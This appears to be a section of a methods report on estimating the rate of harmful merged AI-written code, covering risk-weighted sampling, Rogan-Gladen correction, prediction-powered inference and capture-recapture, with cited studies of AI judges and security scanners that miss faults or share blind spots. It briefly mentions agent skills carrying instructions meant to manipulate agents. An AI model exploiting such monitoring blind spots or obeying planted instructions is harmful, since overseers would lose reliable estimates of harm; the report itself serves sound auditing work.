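Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Its system sets each item's chance of selection based on how many people saw it and on a risk score from a machine-learning model. A small constant in the formula gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model then judges whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and the system weights the item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The risk score does not affect whether an item counts as a violation.

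For three types of prohibited content, this method made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11.4 times as high as sampling by views alone did. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a less accurate risk score, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. Weighting the sample very strongly by the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did.

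These results show that the sampling method works at scale, but Pinterest's samples are far larger than would be practical for a code audit. The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for the three types of content, which is possible only because a language model does most of the labelling. Judging an image is also much easier than setting up and running a software project.

Pinterest's rate also weights each item by its views. A code audit could similarly weight each change by how many people use the affected feature. The result would measure how often users encounter harmful changes, which could differ a lot from the share of changes that are harmful.

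### Why 300 changes from ten projects are not enough

Taking many changes from a few projects makes the sample less informative, because changes in the same project often share strengths and weaknesses, as the experiments with insecure surrounding code showed. Auditors may still be tempted to do this, because setting up a project so that its code runs can take longer than reviewing a change.

The standard correction uses a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if changes from the same project are no more alike than changes from different projects, and 1 if all the changes in a project are equally harmful or harmless. If auditors take m changes from each project, a sample of n changes is worth about

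n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for harmful side effects. The table uses an invented value of 0.1.

| Projects | Changes from each | Equivalent independent changes | Upper limit if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.9% |

Finding no harm in 300 changes from ten projects would rule out only rates above about 4%. A company that samples directly from a list of all its own changes needs this correction to draw conclusions about other companies' projects, but not to estimate its own rate.

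Public data can be concentrated in a few projects. In Qi and colleagues' dataset, 2 of 502 projects supplied 121 of the 1,105 speed fixes that maintainers had accepted or rejected. One of the two accepted 95% of its fixes and the other 54%, so an audit's result could depend heavily on which one the auditor included.

### METR's review of AI patches

The closest published example is a March 2026 review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited four maintainers from three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without being told which patches came from AI.

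The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Without this comparison, a reader might blame AI for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

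The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The 95% interval for the 68% is about 54% to 80%, so the score of 50% could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals leave out this source of error.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Breaking other code is the closest match to a harmful side effect. But a patch that failed to fix the issue and also broke other code could be recorded only as a failed fix, so an audit should record every harm it finds.

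The review differs from an audit of merged work in several other ways. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a team usually corrects a patch before merging it, so the rejection rate is probably higher than it would be for merged code. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated tests, and only one person reviewed each patch. METR also deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, which an audit of side effects would need to keep. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are dated by late 2026.

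### Has anyone done this for merged AI code?

A limited search found no published audit in which a company or public body inspected a random sample of merged AI-written changes for harm. Companies may do such audits privately.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sampled 717 agent pull requests, balanced across agents and projects, which is close to the sampling this audit needs. Reviewers read them by hand, but for the 364 merged ones they recorded how people had interacted with the agent, not whether the code did any damage.

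*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The audits might encourage more careful review, but they test people's understanding rather than whether the code is harmful. The paper also describes a proposal for companies to track defect rates by severity and time to discovery. That would help measure how long harms stay hidden, but only for defects that somebody eventually finds.

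Some companies now merge a lot of code that no second person has read, so the lack of published audits matters more. Vercel describes one such case in *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton puts Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic at about 80%.

Google could run an unusually good audit, because its tools record whether a person or an AI produced each piece of code as it is written. Tran and colleagues used these records to study 3.52 million changes. AI-generated C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but teams reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers are catching the fatal errors. But teams revert only changes whose problems they notice, so the lower revert rate could also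 mean that problems in AI-generated code are harder to see. Auditing a random sample of a few thousand of these changes could help tell the two explanations apart.

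## How can an estimate allow for checkers that miss faults or raise false alarms?

Checkers in an audit, whether people, programs or AI models, miss some faults, which lowers the measured rate, and flag some changes that are fine, which raises it. Researchers can correct the rate if they know the checker's recall, the share of faulty changes it flags, and its specificity, the share of fault-free changes it passes. Epidemiologists call the true share of faulty items the prevalence.

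### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A checker flags a change either because the change is faulty and the checker caught it, or because the change is fine and the checker raised a false alarm. The flagged share is therefore

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

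Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, which are language models used to decide whether an item is right or wrong.

Suppose a checker flags 60 of 1,000 merged changes, or 6%. Its recall is 40%, about the share of silent faults that people caught in the Python experiment, and its specificity is 98%. The estimated prevalence is 0.04 / 0.38, or about 10.5%, which means about 105 of the changes are faulty. The checker catches 42 of these and misses 63, and it wrongly flags 18 of the other 895 changes, for a total of 60 flags.

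If the specificity is 94% instead, the top of the fraction is 0.06 + 0.94 − 1 = 0, so the estimate falls to zero. A checker with that specificity would flag about 60 of 1,000 changes even if all of them were fine.

| Specificity | Prevalence if recall is 20% | If recall is 40% | If recall is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 26.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
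| 96% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every entry in the table is consistent with the checker flagging 6% of changes. If the specificity is below 94%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. A negative result can come from chance or from a specificity figure that doesn't apply to the changes being checked.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Suppose only 1% of changes are faulty, and the checker has the same 40% recall and 98% specificity. Among 1,000 changes, it catches 4 of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 others, so about five in six warnings are false. If 2% of changes were faulty, the flagged share would rise only from 2.4% to 2.8%. A small error in the specificity could easily hide that difference.

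Even when an AI reviewer is very accurate, most of its warnings can be false if faults are rare. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and a piece of code describing part of a computer chip, and asked whether the code was correct. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces, but the share of correct pieces that the models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the best, caught 96.5% of the faulty pieces and accepted 98.2% of the correct ones. Half of the code in the test was faulty. If only 1% had been, nearly two thirds of Haiku's warnings would have been false.

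Running a checker several times finds more faults but also adds false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one AI reading caught 10.7% of faulty programs that had already passed the visible tests. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs, counting a program as flagged if any reading flagged it. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of correct programs. The correction uses the gap between the share of faulty programs caught and the share of correct programs flagged to distinguish faulty code from correct code. This gap was slightly smaller with twenty readings (12 points) than with eight (14 points).

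Researchers therefore need to know the specificity very precisely. If a checker flags 2 of 100 fault-free changes, its estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.2% to 7%. In the example with 6% flagged, that uncertainty alone would allow any prevalence from zero to about 14%. Testing the checker on 1,000 fault-free changes and getting 20 false alarms would narrow the prevalence range to about 8% to 12%.

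### Measuring recall with planted faults

Measuring recall requires known faults, which are hard to collect when faults are rare. If 1% of changes are faulty, experts have to inspect about 5,000 changes to find 50 faulty ones. Researchers can instead plant 50 faults and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 20, its recall is 40%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. In the example, this range gives a prevalence between about 8% and 16%.

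Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make recall measured on them too high and the corrected prevalence too low. Mahmud compared the two on 42 chip designs. The natural faults came from AI models' failed attempts to write the code, and a program planted the others by changing a single operation. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that planted faults are easier to spot because each changes one visible symbol, whereas an AI model's own mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right.

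This difference would hardly affect a corrected prevalence, because the reviewers' recall was above 94% for both types of fault. It could matter much more for a weaker checker. If the checker in the example found 60% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, correcting with the 60% figure would give a prevalence of 6.9% instead of 10.5%.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) found a far larger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They scored AI reviewers with F1, which combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct. The best model scored 0.847 on small planted faults and 0.066 on real pull requests. But the real pull requests were also about 20 times longer, and a program had created their answer key by marking whatever a bug fix changed as a bug. Some of those changes only reformatted code, so a reviewer could lose points for correctly ignoring them. The result shows that scores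 from short planted examples don't carry over to real pull requests, but it doesn't separate the effect of natural faults from the effects of length and errors in the answer key.

Planting more realistic faults may help. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used a language model to plant faults, and programmers with more than five years of Python experience couldn't reliably tell them from natural ones. But planted faults that look natural may still be easier or harder to find, so it is safer to measure recall on some natural faults as well.

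### When the answer key is wrong

To measure recall on natural faults, researchers need code that experts have labelled as faulty or fault-free. Mistakes in the labels distort the measured recall and specificity. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty pieces of code that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six made up half of the faults the models had appeared to miss.

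If the labels omit some real faults, a checker's specificity looks too low. *PROBE* (2026) used bugs that maintainers had fixed as its answer key, and coding agents found at most 20.8% of them. A panel of AI judges rated most of the agents' other findings as real bugs too. Counting those findings as false alarms would subtract too much when correcting the estimate.

The way researchers collect known faults can also make a checker look better than it is. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested an AI audit of a project's documentation on 47 outdated statements that the project had since corrected. An earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47, so many of the test errors were of a kind that AI audits are known to catch.

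A checker can also flag faulty work for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of Mahmud's faulty pieces faulty, but identified the real defect in only 41%. The correct recall for the Rogan-Gladen formula is 74%, because the formula uses the number of flagged items, regardless of the checker's explanations. But a team that wants to repair the faults, or count them by type, needs the 41%.

### A correction that barely changed the result

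*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. Its scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models, flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as having at least one vulnerability.

Two security researchers separately labelled 200 skills without seeing the scanner's results, and a third helped settle disagreements. The scanner had flagged 52 of the 63 skills they found vulnerable (82.5%) and passed 129 of the other 137 (94.2%). The corrected prevalence is

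(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.203 / 0.767 = 26.5%

The correction is tiny because the two types of error nearly cancel. At these rates, the scanner misses vulnerabilities in about 4.6% of all skills and raises false alarms on about 4.3%, so it is wrong about nearly one skill in eleven even though the total is almost right.

The published 95% interval is 23.1% to 30.2%, but applying the paper's method to the counts above gives a wider one, about 21% to 31%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled skills, so scanning more skills would hardly reduce it.

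The correction fails for the rarest type of vulnerability, instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The scanner flagged these in only 0.7% of skills. Its published accuracy implies three or four false alarms among the 163 labelled skills without such instructions, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. That rate is higher than the flagged share, so the formula gives a negative prevalence. The labelled set also contained far more of these cases (37 of 200) than the marketplaces appear to, so error rates measured on it may not apply to ordinary skills.

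The 26.5% is for skills rather than merged changes. It also isn't a rate of harmful side effects, because about half of the flagged skills had only minor weaknesses, such as not specifying which version of an outside package to use.

### A judge that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated system with an AI judge passed or failed each of the agent's test conversations. People then read the same conversations in full. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the system had caught two. Across several batches, the system caught about 18%.

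In another batch, the system passed all 100 conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover the true rate from the system's result. When the flagged share is zero, the Rogan-Gladen numerator is specificity − 1, so the estimate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise.

Zero flags can still set an upper limit on the fault rate if the checker's recall is known and above zero. With a recall of 20%, for example, 100 conversations without a flag would make a rate above about 15% unlikely. But the system had caught none of the 23 defects in this batch, and a checker that never flags anything gives the same result whether faults are rare or common.

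The AI judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the system marked none of them as failed, because its verdict didn't depend on the judge's notes or scores. A conversation could fail only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scoring form also had no category for mistakes in handling an order. Of 114 notes about the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order, 113 were filed under "brand voice".

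A recall test should therefore cover the whole process, including how the system turns the judge's output into a verdict. Testing only the language model would have given a much higher recall than the system achieved.

The judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing several replies. Harmful side effects in code can be hard to judge for a similar reason. The line that emptied the shop's sign-up file looks harmless to a checker with no record of what else the file contained.

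Human review isn't a perfect standard either. When two people separately read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If people miss faults, the checker's measured recall covers only the faults people can find.

### Recall is not constant

The correction uses a single recall figure, but recall can depend on how many faults a file contains. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had a language model plant one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in long files of real code, then asked other models to list every type present. The table shows the share that Llama-3.3-70B found.

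| Vulnerabilities in the file | C | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 93.0% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 60.8% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 59.4% |

In C and JavaScript, Llama-3.3-70B listed a few problems and left out the rest. It didn't do this in Python, and the paper has no firm explanation for the difference. The model dates from 2024, so the percentages probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026. But recall measured on files with one fault each could still be too high for files with many.

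Suppose 100 files contain one fault each and 20 files contain nine each, for a total of 280 faults. At the rates for C, the model finds about 94 faults in the first group and 84 in the second, or 178 in total. Dividing 178 by 94.4%, the recall on single-fault files, gives an estimate of about 188 faults, which is about a third below the true total. This error matters because faults cluster, as the experiments with insecure surrounding code showed.

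Missed faults are a smaller problem when counting faulty files instead of individual faults, because a model that finds four of a file's nine vulnerabilities has still flagged the file. An audit that reports the share of changes with at least one harm needs the recall for whole changes, which may well be higher than the recall for individual faults when a change contains several.

The share of faults a checker finds can also vary with their severity. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of AI code review, models found more than half of the major and critical defects on average but a smaller share of the less severe ones. Researchers can allow for this by measuring recall and correcting the rate separately for each level of severity, if they have enough known faults at each level.

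### Combining many AI judgements with a few expert ones

If experts can check a random sample of the same changes that an AI judge checks, researchers don't need to estimate recall and specificity at all. They can use prediction-powered inference, which starts with the AI judge's flagged share and adjusts it by the average error in the expert-checked sample:

prevalence = F + (E − A)

F is the share of the other changes that the AI judge flags, E is the share of the sample that experts find faulty, and A is the share of that sample that the AI judge flags.

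Suppose an AI judge flags 6% of 10,000 changes. Experts check another 500, chosen at random from the same period, and find 45 faulty (9%). The judge flags 25 of those 500 (5%). The judge's rate was 4 percentage points too low in the sample, so adding 4 points to the original 6% gives an estimate of 10%.

The method works even if the judge is poor or its recall varies, because the random sample contains the same mix of faults as the rest. If the judge misses a certain kind of fault every time, the experts' findings correct for this on average. However, the experts must be right, and the method can't correct for harms they miss.

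In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled sample is random and the judge is imperfect. They also examined a tuned version, which relies less on the AI judge when the judge is poor. The table applies their formulas to an invented case with 10,000 changes that only the AI judge checks, 500 that experts also check, and a true prevalence of 10.5%.

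| Method | 95% margin with a weak judge (recall 40%, specificity 98%) | With a strong judge (recall 90%, specificity 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.7 points | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.9 points | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 points | ±1.4 points |
| Tuned version | ±2.4 points | ±1.3 points |

With the weak judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. The formula uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's errors, then divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.38 here, so the uncertainty grows. Prediction-powered inference also uses the labels as direct evidence of the prevalence, but the weak judge adds little to them. The strong judge halves the margin of error, which would take about four times as many expert labels without a judge.

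Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in real data, where AI judges predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to rule out much. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

The Rogan-Gladen formula is still useful when the labelled items don't come from the changes under study. A team can use a checker's recall measured with planted faults or on last year's code, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new expert labels from the current changes. Using the formula this way relies on the checker performing equally well on both sets of code.

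### Comparing agents with people

It is risky to assume that a checker has the same error rates on agent and human code. If it catches a larger share of the faults in agent code than in human code, agents will look more harmful than they are, as with the uneven scrutiny discussed in the first section.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction using error rates shared across models can reverse a ranking. An AI judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 got 4.8 percentage points more of them right than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

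The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its recall + specificity − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points (interval 6 to 24). Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low.

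Companies often publish comparisons without such a correction. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) counts 10.83 issues per pull request in 320 pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship and 6.45 in 150 without them, a ratio of 1.7. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer and classified the issues with its own scheme, which includes formatting and naming. The announcement gives neither a recall nor a false-alarm rate.

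Correcting a count means subtracting the false alarms and dividing the result by recall. If recall was equal in both groups and each pull request had 4 false alarms, the true ratio would be 2.8. If instead the AI pull requests had 7 false alarms each and the others had 3, perhaps because the AI ones were longer, the ratio would be 1.1.

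## Can the overlap between checkers show how many faults all of them missed?

Capture-recapture doesn't need known faults, unlike the corrections in the previous section, which use them to measure what share a checker finds. Two checkers search the same code separately, and researchers use the number of faults both found to estimate how many neither found.

Ecologists use the method to count animals. Suppose a biologist nets 30 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she nets 24 fish, and 12 of them have tags. If tagged fish are as likely to be caught as untagged ones, about half the fish in the lake have tags, so the lake holds about 60.

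For software, let A be the number of faults the first checker finds, B the number the second finds, "both" the number they have in common, and N the unknown total. The first checker's recall is A/N. It should also be about both/B, the share of the second checker's faults that the first one found too. Setting the two equal gives

N = (A × B) / both

If the checkers find 30 and 24 faults, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 faults, so both have missed about 18.

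This formula breaks down when the checkers have nothing in common, and it tends to be too high when they have little. Chapman's version avoids the first problem and reduces the second:

N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1

The estimate here is 58.6 faults in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 75, so the checkers could have missed anywhere from no faults to about 33.

Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, credits Eick and colleagues (1992) with bringing the method to software inspections. Inspections suit the method well because several people read the same code separately and then compare their lists.

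### What happens when an assumption fails

The formula assumes that both checkers search the same set of faults. Suppose the true total is 60, and the team repairs half of the first checker's 30 faults before the second checker starts. The second checker finds 40% of the remaining 45 faults, or 18, and only 6 of those are on the first checker's list. The estimate rises to 30 × 18 / 6 = 90.

Public vulnerability reports have this problem. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined how often different people report the same vulnerability, using 25,358 reports about Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 about Firefox. Other people rediscovered between 4% and 12% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the browser and the type of release. They cite an earlier study of Microsoft's security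 bulletins that found a rate of 7.69%.

Repairs reduce the overlap because people can't rediscover a vulnerability that has already been fixed, so such a small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that an enormous number remain undiscovered. Chromium's developers fixed vulnerabilities in development releases after 12 days on average, and people rediscovered 4.3% of them. In stable releases, fixes took 81 days on average and people rediscovered 8.6%. Stable releases also had more outside reporters (1,297 compared with 198), so the difference in rediscovery rates isn't due to repair time alone.

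The estimate also depends on matching the two lists correctly. If the checkers describe 4 of their 12 shared faults so differently that nobody matches them, the estimate rises to 30 × 24 / 8 = 90. If someone wrongly matches 4 extra pairs, it falls to 45. AI checkers can make matching hard by reporting the wrong place in the code. In a benchmark by the security company Snyk, described below, OpenAI's Codex Security running GPT-5.6 Sol reported the right file for 80 of 108 vulnerabilities, but the right lines for only 34. To avoid relying on line numbers alone, *PROBE* asks an AI judge whether fixing the cause of one reported bug would also fix the other.

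False alarms inflate the estimate because two checkers seldom raise the same one. With 10 false alarms on each list and none in common, the estimate would be 40 × 34 / 12, or about 113. People therefore have to confirm the findings before using the formula.

The checkers also have to work independently. If the second one reads the first one's report before starting, the overlap might grow from 12 to 18, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 40. Checkers with different specialities cause the opposite error. If each mostly finds what the other overlooks, the overlap might be only 6, and the estimate would rise to 120.

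*PROBE* allows a rough calculation with two very different checkers. Over 18 months, the maintainers of 20 projects fixed 2,457 bugs that had been present at the start. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, searching the original code, reported 5,019 bugs, including about 373 of those 2,457. On average, 85% of the reports from the models tested were real. If that rate applies to DeepSeek's reports, the formula gives a total of about 28,000 bugs. This could be far too high, because maintainers and agents look for different things. Agents report more mistakes in arithmetic and comparisons than maintainers do, and fewer cases of incomplete input handling.

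*PROBE* makes its own estimate of the bug pool from how quickly maintainers fix old bugs. It projects that they would fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the original bugs within ten years. The two totals need not agree, because many real bugs may never bother anyone enough to get fixed.

### Easy faults and hard faults

The assumption that does the most damage is that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 60 easy faults, which each checker finds with probability 0.8, and 40 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each checker finds 48 easy faults and 4 hard ones, or 52 in total. Both find

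60 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 38.8

so the estimate is 52 × 52 / 38.8, or about 70, when the truth is 100. The checkers have seen about 65 faults between them. The formula implies that they missed about 5, but they actually missed 35, nearly all of them hard.

The checkers in this example are independent. They agree so often because they both find the easy faults, and this agreement raises the formula's estimate of recall. The planted faults in the Python experiment had a similar range of difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%.

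### AI checkers with the same blind spots

Two runs of the same AI model are not independent checkers. Snyk had Claude Code search ten small JavaScript applications five times and compared its findings with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 different findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Even the best AI configuration found only 81% of the vulnerabilities that the scanner reported, so someone who compared only the repeat runs would wrongly conclude that Claude had found nearly everything.

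In *PROBE*, repeat runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other more than with the maintainers' fixes, by a median factor of 6.3 within the same type of bug. The estimated total number of faults is inversely proportional to the overlap, so comparing two Luna runs would give a total about six times smaller than comparing Luna with the maintainers.

Models from different companies can still miss the same faults. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that each broke an obscure professional rule and had four AI reviewers examine each bug five times. Claude and OpenAI's Codex caught the same three bugs in every run. For those two reviewers, the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3 bugs in total, which implies that they missed none. But Google's Gemini caught a fourth, which broke an aviation rule about reserve fuel. All four reviewers missed the fifth, which broke a rule about which medical codes can serve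 as a patient's main diagnosis, in all 20 runs. Zietsman chose the bugs to be obscure, so the test can't show how common such shared misses are.

Reviewers sometimes lack the information they need to identify a fault. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the 20 readings mentioned earlier missed 57 of 110 faulty programs, and 40 readings by six model families still missed 32. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. More readings of the same text are unlikely to help much with these cases.

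*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced the misses of four AI tools on C and C++ code. In 285 of 307 misses (93%), the tools failed to identify what some functions in the code do, such as which ones release memory, or didn't examine every place where a flaw could be. These shared weaknesses make it unlikely that the tools' misses were independent, though they don't prove that the tools missed the same flaws.

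Pushkar and colleagues found that some models also stop after listing a few faults in a file. If two checkers each report only the three most obvious of a file's nine faults, the formula gives a total of three.

### What more checkers can repair

The two-checker formula allows for one checker being better than the other, but not for some faults being harder to find than others. With more than two checkers, researchers can allow for both. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes four families of capture-recapture models. The simplest treats all faults as equally hard to find and all checkers as equally good at finding them. The others let the difficulty of the faults, the ability of the checkers, or both vary.

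The models that can do so look at how many checkers found each fault. If many faults turned up only once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that never turned up. Chao's lower bound, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions as a way to estimate unseen species, makes this precise:

N is at least D + ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here k is the number of checkers, D is the number of different faults they found, f₁ is the number of faults that exactly one checker found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. The table applies the formula to the program with 60 easy and 40 hard faults, using the average result for independent checkers.

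| Checkers | Faults found | Chao's lower bound | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 70 | 100 |
| 5 | 76 | 89 | 100 |
| 10 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

Chao's bound is no better than the basic formula with two checkers, but it reaches the true total with ten. By then, nearly all the easy faults have turned up several times, and the hard ones are all equally hard. Real faults vary more in difficulty, so the bound would usually stay below the true total.

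Adding more checkers does not help estimate the number of faults that none of them can find. If the same program had another 50 faults that none of the ten checkers could find, the true total would be 150 and the bound would still be 100.

Wang and colleagues used these models to decide when to stop paying the public to test apps. They divided each app's incoming bug reports into batches and treated each batch as a checker. In their worked example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, 7 of which appeared in only one batch and 2 in exactly two. A model in which both bugs and testers vary gives an estimate of 24 bugs in total, and Chao's formula gives at least 22.

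The approach was tested on 218 testing jobs with 46,434 reports. In the second half of a job, the median error in the predicted total was below 3%. However, the true total was defined as the number of bugs people had reported by the end of the job, which leaves out any bug that nobody reported. The test therefore shows that the method can predict future reports, but not that it can count the bugs everyone overlooks.

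### Testing the method where the answer is known

A better test needs code with a known set of faults. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, ran several security checkers on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Some of these came with deliberately insecure demonstration programs, and the researchers had planted others with AI help. They carried out an attack on each one to confirm that it was exploitable. All the researchers work for Snyk, which makes one of the checkers, the static analyser Snyk Code.

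Tal and colleagues didn't use capture-recapture, but their counts are enough to calculate its estimate. In the 15 applications that Snyk had never used in product demonstrations, Snyk Code found 74 of 87 vulnerabilities and Claude Code with Opus 5 found 72. Together they found 83, so they had 74 + 72 − 83 = 63 in common. The estimated total is 74 × 72 / 63, or about 84.6.

This estimate implies that the checkers missed 1.6 faults, when they really missed 4. The estimated total is still within 3% of the true 87 because the checkers had already found 83. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs. Its last row comes from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, in which a set of fixed rules and an AI auditor looked for planted errors in tables of scientific data.

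| Checkers | Known faults | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code and Opus 5, 15 applications | 87 | 74 and 72 | 63 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Snyk Code and Opus 5, all 20 | 108 | 89 and 85 | 73 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Snyk Code and Opus 5 with a different prompt | 105 | 87 and 93 | 82 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Opus 5 and Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Terra | 108 | 85 and 35 | 31 | 7.0 | 19 |
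| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, both in Claude Code | 108 | 85 and 73 | 71 | 0.4 | 21 |
| Fixed rules and an AI auditor | 140 | 92 and 65 | 45 | 21 | 28 |

The estimate was too low for every pair, and worst for the two Claude models. Sonnet 5 found only two vulnerabilities that Opus 5 didn't, and the formula implied that the models had missed practically none, but they had missed 21 between them.

The estimate was closest for the fixed rules and the AI auditor, which work very differently. The auditor never caught duplicated rows or a shuffled column, while the rules often missed errors that only show up when columns or units are compared. Because the two checkers tend to miss different faults, they overlap less, which raises the estimate and offsets part of the underestimate that arises when some faults are harder to find than others.

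Specialisation also explains the third row. Under the instructions in Claude Code's built-in security review, the model must not report one type of vulnerability and may report two others only when it is extremely confident. When Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with an ordinary audit prompt, Opus 5 found more vulnerabilities, and its list became more like Snyk Code's. The estimate of missed vulnerabilities fell from 2.6 to 0.7 although the pair still missed 7, so a better checker can make the estimate less accurate. The researchers ran the new prompt on 19 of the 20 applications, about a month after the main test.

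Even the counts in the "actually missed" column are too low for the web applications. The AI checkers reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that weren't among the known 108 and that Snyk Code hadn't reported. The researchers reproduced all seven by attacking the running programs.

These results suggest treating a capture-recapture total as a minimum when the checkers are similar, so a low estimate of missed faults is weak evidence that few remain.

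### When nobody knows the overlap

Sometimes each checker reports only how many faults it found in each item, without their locations. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, showed that two such lists of counts can still be enough. Items with more faults tend to raise both checkers' counts, so the degree to which the counts rise and fall together contains information about recall. Their simplest formula is

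faults per item = (first checker's average × second checker's average) / covariance of the two counts

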